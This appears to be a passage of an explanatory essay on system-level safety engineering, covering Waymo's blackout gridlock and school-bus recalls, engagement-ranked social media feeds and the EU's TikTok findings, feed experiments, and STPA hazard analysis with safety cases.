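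Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, dispatchers at the city's 911 centre called Waymo's hotline 31 times. The calls totalled two hours and 36 minutes, most of it spent on hold, and one lasted 53 minutes.

SFMTA identified three incidents in which a Waymo car hindered the fire department:

- Firefighters who arrived at the burning substation at 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car to make room for other units.
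- An ambulance sent out at 5:14 pm met a stationary Waymo car on the way. Staff rang the hotline at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55 pm, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:32 pm, the city sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and sent robotaxi companies a message to avoid the area. A Waymo car fully blocked Grant Avenue and held up one of the units. At 5:53 pm, a dispatcher was still on hold.

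Stationary Waymo cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven reported incidents, one of which caused a 41-minute delay. Reports to the city peaked between 6 pm and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension did not clear the streets because cars already on the road still had to park or return to a depot.

SFMTA is careful about how much of the disruption it attributes to Waymo. The 911 centre received 3,978 calls that day, against an average of 2,785, and the large majority had nothing to do with robotaxis. City workers keep records to run emergency services, so they do not reliably note what a robotaxi did. This probably explains why Waymo and the city disagree about how often first responders had to move a car. Waymo knows of two cases, while the city documented at least four and believes it missed others.

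### Why the cars piled up

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered several explanations, which he labelled as speculation. The cars might have lost their wireless connection, or their software might have rejected the agents' advice. He also suspected that Waymo had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests when there were too many. In a post on 23 December, Waymo confirmed a spike in requests and a backlog, but did not say how well it had managed the queue.

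Such a backlog can form even if every car and agent performs as specified. Suppose a company has 600 cars in a blacked-out district, and each meets a dark signal after every 3 minutes of driving. At some of these signals, the car stops and asks for confirmation. The company's 40 agents each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 80 a minute.

If 10% of encounters prompt a request, the 600 cars meet about 200 dark signals a minute and send about 20 requests. Each requesting car waits half a minute while an agent handles its request, so about 20 × 0.5 = 10 cars are stopped at any time. Thirty of the 40 agents are idle.

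Now suppose the cars are less certain and send requests at 50% of the signals. If all 600 were driving, they would send 100 requests a minute, 20 more than the agents can answer, and a queue would form. But cars in the queue stand still and send no new requests, so the queue stops growing once the moving cars send only 80 requests a minute. Each moving car sends one request every 6 minutes, so this happens when 480 cars are moving and 120 are standing.

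If the cars send a request at every signal, each moving car sends one every 3 minutes. Just 240 moving cars then keep all the agents busy, and the other 360 are stopped.

| Encounters that prompt a request | Requests per minute | Cars standing | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 20 | about 10 | 30 seconds |
| 50% | 80 | 120 | 1.5 minutes |
| 100% | 80 | 360 | 4.5 minutes |

The number of standing cars can rise much faster than the number of requests. At 40%, about 38 cars are standing and nearly all the agents are busy, but the cars hardly have to queue. At 50%, three times as many are standing. A manager who watched only the response times would see little change until the agents were almost fully occupied.

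The waiting cars do limit the length of the queue, but only because they have stopped carrying passengers. The example also understates the problem because it ignores the traffic behind a stopped car. Smith noticed that some of Waymo's cars in San Francisco were blocking others. An agent may then have to free a particular car before the rest can move, which is difficult if the company handles each car as a separate case.

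Testing a single car could not reveal this problem. A car that requests help at every dark signal gets an answer in 30 seconds if no other car is requesting it, and it makes the same cautious decision whether it is alone or one of 600. Testing the agents at normal demand would not reveal the problem either. The stops of four and a half minutes occur only when hundreds of cars request help at once, as they do in a power cut. Because a power cut is a shared cause, like the flood or software error that disables two backups together, average demand is a poor guide to how many agents a company needs.

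Growth makes the problem worse. If the company in the example doubles its fleet to 1,200 cars but keeps 40 agents, and cars request help at half the signals, the number of cars moving stays at 480 and the number standing rises by 600 to 720. If the company also doubles the number of agents, the standing share stays at 20%, but this means 240 cars standing in the same streets. SFMTA therefore wants emergency plans to grow with the fleet, which Waymo plans to expand about fivefold.

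### Waymo's changes after the blackout

Waymo has made two main technical changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now sets off an internal alert, so staff can react sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars there more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo's representatives said the company had also updated how the cars handle dead signals, revised its procedures for power cuts and improved its ability to bring in staff during major incidents.

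In the invented example, marking the region would be more effective than hiring agents. If cars request confirmation at every signal, doubling the number of agents would reduce the number of standing cars from 360 to 120. Cutting requests to 10% of signals would reduce it to about 10 without any new agents. The drawback is that cars would make more decisions without human confirmation at intersections where every other driver is improvising.

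The changes leave some gaps. Waymo's representatives could not say at the hearing how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. They also would not commit to the fire and emergency departments' recommendation that the city's "avoid the area" messages feed directly into Waymo's software. A trial with a few cars cannot show whether the changes are enough. Waymo would need to simulate a blackout with the whole fleet, its agents and its hotline, or see how they perform in the next real one.

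Waymo told the CPUC that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's rulemaking. The company called the combination of circumstances a novel challenge, and the blackout was severe enough for the city to advise people to stay at home. But Waymo could have rehearsed for a blackout. San Francisco has planned for major earthquakes for years, and an earthquake can cut power, block roads and start fires at the same time. There had also been a smaller warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline, lasting 38 minutes in total, without an effective response. The company dealt with that problem only after the mayor sent a text message. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation had recommended emergency planning for transport systems, including what it called "break-the-glass" plans.

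Smith also asks what a car should do while it waits. In the levels engineers use to classify automated driving, a level 4 system must be able to bring the car to a safe stop without human help, whereas a level 3 system relies on a person who is ready to take over. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, may belong in level 3. He wants the industry standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. Testers would then have to check where a car stops and for how long, as well as whether it stops.

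### A software change and the school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a sign that swings out from its side. Waymo's cars often stopped, but some set off again too early. Waymo explained one cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

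The driving software had an older feature that keeps cars from getting in the way of priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. This feature had not caused the problem before Waymo released new software on 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet had by mid-September. The release changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car drive on, past the flashing lights.

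Getting out of a bus's way is usually considerate, and a prediction method can improve on average but get worse in a few situations. Neither the new predictions nor the unchanged feature would have sent a car past a school bus on its own, so a test of the predictions against recorded traffic could easily have missed the danger.

The first event Waymo later traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a Waymo car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus while students were getting off. NHTSA judged that similar incidents had likely happened earlier, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

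Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company fixed all the affected cars so that moving out of another vehicle's way no longer took priority over staying stopped for a school bus. By then its cars had received 12 citations linked to the behaviour, but there had been no collisions.

The Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes. In one of them, a car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars at certain times. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask the company whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall.

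On 10 December, Waymo filed recall 25E-084, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Under US law, a recall is a manufacturer's formal remedy for a safety defect, and it can be a software update. Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them, so none had to go to a garage. The company said the updates had meaningfully improved its cars' performance (Shepardson, 2025, *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses*).

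### The wrong answer in Austin

A month later, an empty Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, this time after its software had sent a question to a person. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety improvements, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

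At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, the bus had stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction and no divider. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The Waymo car, coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

The car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth vehicle passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in total, and none of them crashed.

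Here the car's first decision was right, and the extra check made the outcome worse. The November correction dealt with cars that decided on their own that they were in the way, so it could not correct an agent's wrong answer. Both failures create the same hazard, a car moving past a bus while children may be crossing. An engineer who starts from that hazard would look for every way it could occur. In Leveson's terms, the constraint is that no car may pass a bus whose signals are active, and somebody has to enforce it on both the software and the agents.

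One option is to keep the car stopped if either the agent or the car's software detects an active signal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent wrongly clears the car to pass 1% of school buses with active signals, and that the software independently misses 1% of extended stop arms. For every 10,000 such buses, requiring both to agree would reduce the number of cars that wrongly pass from 100, with the agent alone, to one. The real benefit would be smaller, because glare or a parked van that hides the signal from the software may also hide it from an agent who relies on the car's cameras.

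This rule would also cause more unnecessary stops. A car that misidentified another vehicle as a school bus would stay stopped even after an agent had correctly told it to go. The blackout showed what can happen when too many cars stand and wait, so Waymo can't make remote assistance safer just by making the cars less likely to follow agents' advice. It has to weigh illegal passes against blocked streets, and neither the people who design the agents' screens nor those who train the driving model can settle that tradeoff alone.

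Waymo noted in the recall report that it had considered how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. Five other vehicles did so in the few moments that the NTSB describes, so the comparison is relevant. But a human driver's bad habit affects only that driver's trips, while the recalled software was in more than 3,000 cars that could all make the same mistake until Waymo changed the software.

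### The recall query

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA uses recall queries to examine whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's notice, which refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and states that "a majority" of those NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA kept the total confidential in the notice.

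Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The lack of citations is encouraging but limited evidence of improvement, because a car can pass a school bus without being cited. Waymo's own recall report describes one such event, on 22 September, which the company found through its monitoring and which led to no citation. Schools also close for much of the summer, so the period since March contains fewer school days than its length suggests.

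NHTSA's statement that the majority of incidents came after the correction does not show whether the rate fell. Suppose that Waymo's cars had illegally passed 10 buses in the two months before the correction and 20 in the next eight months of school. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the correction, but the monthly rate would have halved from 5 to 2.5. The same majority could also have occurred if the rate had not fallen. Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth without the confidential total, the dates of the incidents and the number of school buses that the cars met.

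Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses after the correction, and in one case a remote agent had given the wrong answer. Waymo has explained how a change to its software caused earlier incidents. Investigators have not yet determined why the agent in Michigan answered "No". The NTSB is still determining the probable cause of that incident and of similar ones in Austin, including one on 14 January that involved a bus on a special-needs route. NHTSA is examining whether the correction was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Some of those incidents may have involved remote agents and others only the driving software, so it would be premature to attribute them all to either.

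On 30 November 2026, Waymo issued two recalls to correct other behaviour, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Some cars had entered closed freeway lanes, and some had failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand.

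## How harm arises in a social media feed as a whole

Waymo traced its first school bus failures to one software release. A social media feed may cause harm without a faulty release. The harm can come from a feedback loop between the ranking software, the user and the people who make the posts, even when every part of the loop works as intended.

### The loop, step by step

1. A model predicts how the user will react to each candidate post.
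2. The platform shows the posts with the highest weighted scores, as X does.
3. The user reacts by liking, commenting, watching to the end or scrolling past.
4. The platform records the reaction and uses it to make the next predictions.
5. Creators notice which posts did well and make more like them, which changes the next set of candidates.

The reactions in step 3 can be slight. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) notes that Twitter's model predicted ten reactions in April 2023, including staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. Someone who lingers on a post may be enjoying it, upset by it or out of the room, and the platform records much the same thing in each case. The paper therefore distinguishes between revealed preferences, meaning what people engage with, and stated preferences, meaning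 what they say they want to see.

In step 4, the platform learns only about posts it has shown. This resembles the predictive policing example, in which officers mostly recorded crime in the districts they patrolled. If the feed stops showing football videos to a lonely teenager, the platform collects no evidence about whether she would have watched them.

Step 5 usually takes longer than the others. Users also change the loop by following accounts the feed has shown them. They may then keep seeing those accounts even if they later switch to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first.

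### How permitted videos can add up to a harmful feed

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 15-year-old watches 100 short videos a day. Five are about loneliness or sadness, the other 95 are about everything else, and none of them breaks the platform's rules. The platform scores videos with a simple weighted sum:

score = P(watches to the end) + 2 × P(likes)

| Type of video | Chance of watching to the end | Chance of a like | Score |
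|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 50% | 5% | 0.60 |
| Other | 36% | 2% | 0.40 |

Suppose also that the platform divides the next day's 100 places in proportion to the total score that each type earned. On the first day, the sad videos earn 5 × 0.6 = 3 points and the others earn 95 × 0.4 = 38. Sad videos therefore get 3 ÷ 41, or about 7%, of the places on day 2. If the platform repeats this calculation every day, the feed changes as follows:

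| Day | Sad videos out of 100 | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 41 |
| 4 | 15 | 43 |
| 8 | 47 | 49 |
| 11 | 75 | 55 |
| 15 | 94 | 59 |

Every day, the teenager finishes and likes videos exactly as often as the model predicts, and the content classifier is right to let each video through. If the company compared this feed with an older one, it might call the new one a success, because the total score has risen by 43%. To see the problem, somebody would have to look at the sequence of videos that one person receives.

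The platform could limit each theme to 20 of every 100 videos. But this limit relies on another component, the classifier that labels the themes. If the classifier treats loneliness, heartbreak and insomnia as three separate themes, the feed can still contain 60 sad videos.

Real feeds are more complicated than this one because they rank individual videos and may add unfamiliar subjects to find out what else a user likes. The loop can also correct itself. If the teenager got bored after 20 sad videos a day and began to skip them, the videos' score would fall below 0.4 and their share of the feed would shrink. Whether people get bored or keep watching depends on the people, so engineers have to observe them using the feed.

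### The European Commission's findings on TikTok

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, a notice of 6 November 2026, describes such a loop. The more a user interacts with one type of content, the more TikTok's feed recommends similar content, which the Commission calls the "rabbit hole effect". The Commission considers this potentially harmful when the content is about, for example, sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. It has preliminarily found that TikTok breached the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their design every year and reduce them.

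European Commission investigators deliberately chose videos that were neither illegal nor against TikTok's rules, according to Martin (2026) in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. One example was the "what I eat in a day" trend, which can look harmless until a vulnerable person sees hundreds of such videos. The Commission obtained internal documents and data, and analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. An official said the team had not needed the exact algorithm. This is plausible because the alleged harm lies in the sequence of videos, which investigators can observe without the code.

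The Commission considers TikTok's safeguards against repetition ineffective. It found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while. It also criticised TikTok's "dispersion" techniques, which are meant to break up runs of similar videos. It wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users explicitly say they want instead of on signals such as viewing time.

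TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate", as Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026) reported. The Commission keeps its specific testing methods secret so that platforms cannot game them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it makes it hard for outside researchers to settle the dispute by checking how often or how quickly an ordinary account ends up in a rabbit hole.

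In its 2025 risk assessment, which uses the term "Concentrated Content", TikTok itself accepted that repeated viewing can harm well-being even when every video follows the rules (Isola, 2026, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*). It rated the wider category of online engagement risks as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them.

The lower rating was based partly on how many videos TikTok had removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola points out that dispersion deals with videos TikTok does not remove. The removal figures may therefore be good evidence about the moderation team, but they cannot show whether TikTok is still recommending a fifth permitted video on the same theme to a user.

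The earlier finding, of 6 February 2026, concerns the features that keep people watching, including infinite scroll and autoplay. The European Commission argued that a constant supply of new videos can put users into "autopilot mode". It also criticised TikTok for ignoring signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. It suggested that TikTok disable infinite scroll over time, adapt the recommender system, and introduce effective screen breaks, including at night. TikTok rejects this finding too.

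The Commission issued the two findings separately, but the features they describe can reinforce each other. In the invented example, the platform recalculates the feed after every 100 videos. If infinite scroll and autoplay led the teenager to watch 200 a day, the feed would reach 94% sad videos in one week instead of two. Testing the recommender alone would not reveal this effect, and neither would testing infinite scroll with randomly selected videos.

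Neither finding is final. TikTok has the right to examine the investigation file and respond in writing, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* that the process has taken a year or more in earlier cases. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its global annual revenue.

### Experiments on whole feeds

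Most published experiments on whole feeds have measured political effects. They often report results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people's answers vary. By a common convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 US users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet. Compared with the newest tweets, the tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the user's political opponents (by 0.24), and they left users feeling worse about those opponents (by 0.17).

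Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than the newest tweets (0.06 SD), but they rated its political tweets lower (0.18 SD). In Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm had increased the time people spent on the platform. An engineer who relied on time spent would have missed that users were less satisfied with the political tweets.

The researchers also re-ranked the tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets hostile towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. The result is relevant to the Commission's proposal for TikTok, since a feed based on stated preferences might reduce anger and hostility but make the feed more politically one-sided. However, Milli and colleagues had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from,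 and a platform with a much larger supply might avoid this trade-off.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment on 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign, in which researchers changed what people saw while they used the platform. Affective polarization means hostility towards the opposing party. A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a language model, which checked for eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. If a political post showed at least four, the extension could move it.

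The experiment lasted ten days, and the first three served as a baseline. For one group, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. Each group had its own control group. Participants then rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

Feelings toward the opposing party warmed by 2.1 points when hostile posts became rarer and cooled by 2.5 points when they became more common. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. But the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be very small.

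Participants also reported less anger and sadness while using the feed with fewer hostile posts, but this difference was gone by the final survey. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes. A company might therefore be able to reduce hostile posts without losing much engagement, although a larger study could still find a small loss.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), a large field experiment, supports this conclusion with a different set of feeds. It compared unaltered feeds with five alternative ranking algorithms, four of which were designed to reduce polarization. It found a statistically significant reduction in polarization, which the paper's full title describes as possible "without Sacrificing Engagement".

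*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent large study of X's own algorithm. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active US users to either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the study could measure the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

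Turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved an overall index of views on policy and current news in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25% of participants who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political views. Neither switch significantly changed affective polarization, party loyalty or well-being.

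A small change in political opinion shows that the choice of feed can affect users in ways that the accuracy of engagement predictions does not measure, though people will disagree about whether such a change is a harm.

Academics and Meta ran two large experiments during the 2020 US election and found no such effect. One covered more than 20,000 users on each of Facebook and Instagram. For three months, a randomly chosen minority got chronological feeds while the rest kept the algorithmic feed. The people with chronological feeds spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably differ from those of the other users.

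The other experiment, *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, covered about 23,000 Facebook users. For some of them, the researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. These participants also saw less uncivil content and less content from sources that repeatedly post misinformation, but their political attitudes did not change detectably on any of eight measures.

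### Why the results differ

In both the 2020 experiments and the X study, turning an algorithm off had little effect on political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm. After the experiment, 11.7% of participants who had switched from the chronological feed to the algorithm followed conservative accounts, compared with 8.0% of those who had not switched. The chronological feeds of participants who had used the algorithm also contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the other group's.

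If this explanation is right, an experiment that turns the algorithm off starts too late to measure the algorithm's main effect. Another possibility is that people who choose the chronological feed, as only 24% of participants had before the study, respond differently to new content. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics but could not rule out differences in personality.

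The timing of the questions matters too. Milli and colleagues asked people for their reaction to each tweet, and an effect should be easiest to detect at that point. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, showing fewer hostile posts warmed feelings by 3.2 points in surveys inside the feed but by 2.1 points in the survey afterwards. The 2020 studies measured general attitudes over weeks or months. All these results could be correct if a feed changes people's feelings briefly and their settled attitudes much less.

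The experiments also differed in what they changed. A chronological feed removes some angry posts but also changes much else, such as how many posts come from news organisations. Piccardi and colleagues moved only the posts they suspected of causing hostility. Political posts made up 32% of what their participants viewed before the intervention. On Facebook in 2020, only a small proportion of what users saw was explicitly about politics or news, so changes to the feed could affect less political content.

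Research on YouTube gives another reason not to assume that slanted recommendations quickly change minds. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* reports limited effects on polarization in three experiments with slanted and balanced recommendations on gun policy and the minimum wage.

### What short experiments leave out

An experiment with 5,000 participants leaves the rest of the platform unchanged. Creators still get attention from everyone else, so they have no reason to change what they post. Both groups therefore see posts from creators who have adapted to engagement ranking. If those creators' posts have become angrier over the years, the chronological feed contains some of that anger too, and the difference between the groups will be smaller than the algorithm's total effect.

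Researchers can simulate the effects of changing every user's feed at once. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) estimates that a switch to chronological order would reduce engagement by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although engagement would rise in about a third of the months studied. Attention would also spread more evenly across the accounts that users already follow. But the simulated effects come entirely from existing relationships between users and accounts, so they cannot show how creators would behave if angry posts no longer brought them a larger audience.

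Small experiments are also bad at detecting rare harm. Suppose a feed raises the yearly rate of some serious harm from 2 to 3 per 1,000 users. In an experiment with 2,500 people in each group, the group using the feed would have about 7.5 cases in a year and the other group about 5, a difference that could easily be chance. TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026). If the increase applied to all of them, there would be 170,000 more cases a year.

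Finally, the political experiments provide little evidence about the teenagers in the TikTok investigation. Milli and colleagues and Piccardi and colleagues recruited only adults, and their main questions were about politics. The X study found no average effect on adults' well-being, but that does not rule out harm to a 14-year-old who receives hundreds of videos about dieting.

### Testing safety features in the working app

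Researchers can also test a platform's safeguards as an ordinary user would. In 2025, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, tested Instagram's teen safety features this way with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. Child-safety groups, including Fairplay and the Molly Rose Foundation, supported the work. The resulting report, *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, describes tests of 47 features that Meta, Instagram's owner, had announced.

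| Result | Features | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Worked as described | 8 | 17% |
| Reduced harm but had limitations | 9 | 19% |
| No longer available or ineffective | 30 | 64% |

The team used test accounts for teenagers and adults. A mode that silences notifications at night worked, but small changes to a search term could get around the blocks on searches for harmful subjects. Such a block could pass a component test in which engineers enter the terms on their own list, and still fail when a teenager leaves out a space.

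Meta replied that the report misrepresented its efforts and misstated how its tools work. It also said that teenagers with these protections saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night.

Meta's statement about outcomes and the team's counts could both be true. A few effective features, such as private accounts by default, might account for most of the improvement even if 30 others did little. The count weights minor and important features equally, and the tests don't measure how many teenagers come to harm. They do show that a list of announced features is weak evidence of protection. Meta's figures would be stronger evidence if outside researchers could check how the company chose its comparison group.

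### Why the harm is hard to define and attribute

Harm from a feed is harder to establish than whether a car passed a stopped school bus, because somebody first has to decide what counts as harm. In the car's case, investigators can determine the time and place, and Waymo's records show what the software did. Lost sleep is a fairly clear example of harm from a feed. Sad videos are less clear, because a lonely teenager may find comfort in the first few and feel worse after the hundredth. A rule about individual videos cannot account for this difference, and any limit on repetition will be too strict for some people and too loose for others.

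Cause and effect are also hard to separate. Suppose that depressed teenagers watch 40 sad videos a day and other teenagers watch 10. The videos could be causing depression, depression could be leading teenagers to seek out the videos, or both could be happening in a feedback loop. Most teenagers also use several platforms, so even a proven effect of social media would not show which company's feed was responsible. Plaintiffs in US trials over platform design face the same problem.

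Random assignment can answer the question for a large group, but the companies are best placed to do it at the necessary scale. Martin describes a case in which TikTok did so. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg, the company introduced design changes intended to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. The group included a 16-year-old boy who died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. In August 2026, US senators demanded answers from TikTok about his death.

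His place in the control group does not prove that the safeguard would have saved him. Comparing the control group with the other 90% of users could show how much the safeguard reduced repeated exposure, and perhaps whether it reduced serious harm. Outside researchers can make that comparison only if TikTok gives them the data.

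## Testing a whole system and arguing that it is safe

TikTok's control group could show how well a safeguard worked only once people were using the feed. Engineers would rather find dangerous interactions before release, and hazard analysis helps them do that. They also have to convince other people that they have looked hard enough. A safety case explains why the service is acceptably safe, with evidence from tests, simulation and real use.

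### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is the hazard analysis that goes with STAMP, Leveson's theory of accidents as failures of control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, describe four steps:

1. Define the losses and hazards. A loss is anything that the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a death, a wrecked vehicle or a leak of private data.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives.
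3. Find the unsafe control actions. For each instruction in the drawing, analysts consider whether a hazard could arise because a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it up for the wrong length of time.
4. Find the scenarios that could cause each unsafe control action, or that could stop a safe one from taking effect.

Hazards in step 1 should not mention components. "Brake failure" is a possible cause of a hazard, and an analyst who starts from it may overlook the danger of a car with working brakes driving past a school bus. Leveson and Thomas also suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards, because gaps are hard to notice in a long one. Analysts then turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "no car may pass a school bus with active signals."

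### One control action, worked through

Consider a robotaxi that has stopped and asked for help, and a remote agent who can tell it to proceed. An analyst might begin with two losses, an injury and a late ambulance or fire engine. The matching hazards are:

- **H1:** a car moves through a space that people may be crossing.
- **H2:** a car stands where an emergency vehicle needs to pass.

The control structure has managers at the top, who decide how many agents are on duty, how to train them and what their screens show. The agents advise the driving software, which controls the car. The car sends camera images and its question back up to the agent, and the managers receive statistics on response times. The control structure should also include firefighters, since they can direct the car with hand signals or call the hotline.

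"Proceed" can be unsafe in all four ways:

| "Proceed" is... | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Given | The agent clears the car while a school bus has its stop arm out | H1 |
| Not given | The road is clear, but no agent answers and the car blocks a fire engine | H2 |
| Given at the wrong time | A child steps off the kerb after the agent looks at the image but before the car moves | H1 |
| In force too long | The car applies permission for one junction to the next one | H1 |

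In step 4, the analyst looks for reasons why an agent might clear a car to pass a school bus. Glare might hide the stop arm, or the agent might think "active signals" means the bus's turn signals. The agent might assume that the software would refuse to pass a school bus anyway, while the software relies on the agent to decide. Managers might also reward quick answers. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, notes that analysts can include a model of what the human operator knows and intends. Such a model would help find the agent's mistaken belief about the software, which no test of the software alone could reveal.

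These are possible explanations for such an error, not findings about the agent's wrong answer in Austin.

Each scenario suggests a different requirement. A clearer question would address the confusion about signals, and permission that expires after two seconds would reduce the danger to the child at the kerb. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) describes other safeguards inside the vehicle, such as a lower speed limit near objects and a safe stop if the connection fails. But a car that stops whenever the connection fails may create H2. Analysts therefore repeat the steps after every change to the control structure.

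### What STPA found in AI products

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applied STPA to three AI products: a model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, software that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

In the sepsis case, they identified a hazard in which a doctor trusts or misreads an imperfect warning and misdiagnoses a baby. An audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could give acceptable results and still miss this hazard, because the hazard also depends on the doctor. The control structure can also differ between hospitals. If a hospital requires doctors to follow the warnings, the software in effect controls the doctors, even though its designers describe it as decision support.

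Teams often lacked feedback from each other. For example, the people who train an image generator often use a dataset that another group collected years earlier and have no way to ask that group about it. Rismani and colleagues also extended the method to cover scenarios in which an AI system's abilities change faster than its safeguards because the system is retrained or used more widely.

The four steps needed little adaptation, but this is only modest evidence that STPA makes AI products safer. The lead author did all three analyses, which the co-authors and outside experts checked, and nobody measured whether the products later caused less harm. An earlier study of image generators, *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), found that analysts could identify many hazards without detailed information about the model. This matters for regulators and researchers, who rarely get such information.

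Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes those methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They developed STPA, so they have an interest in the result, and other users have found it demanding. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls it labour-intensive and dependent on experts. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), researchers studying public-sector algorithms asked participants to help only with the control structure because the full analysis was too complex.

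### Safety cases

STPA produces a list of hazards and constraints. The developer then has to show in a safety case that it has dealt with them. A safety case consists of a claim about safety, evidence, an argument that connects the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions the argument depends on.

Here is an invented example for a robotaxi:

- **Claim:** a car in front of an ambulance clears the way within 20 seconds.
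- **Argument:** the car hears the siren in time and pulls into the next free space at the kerb.
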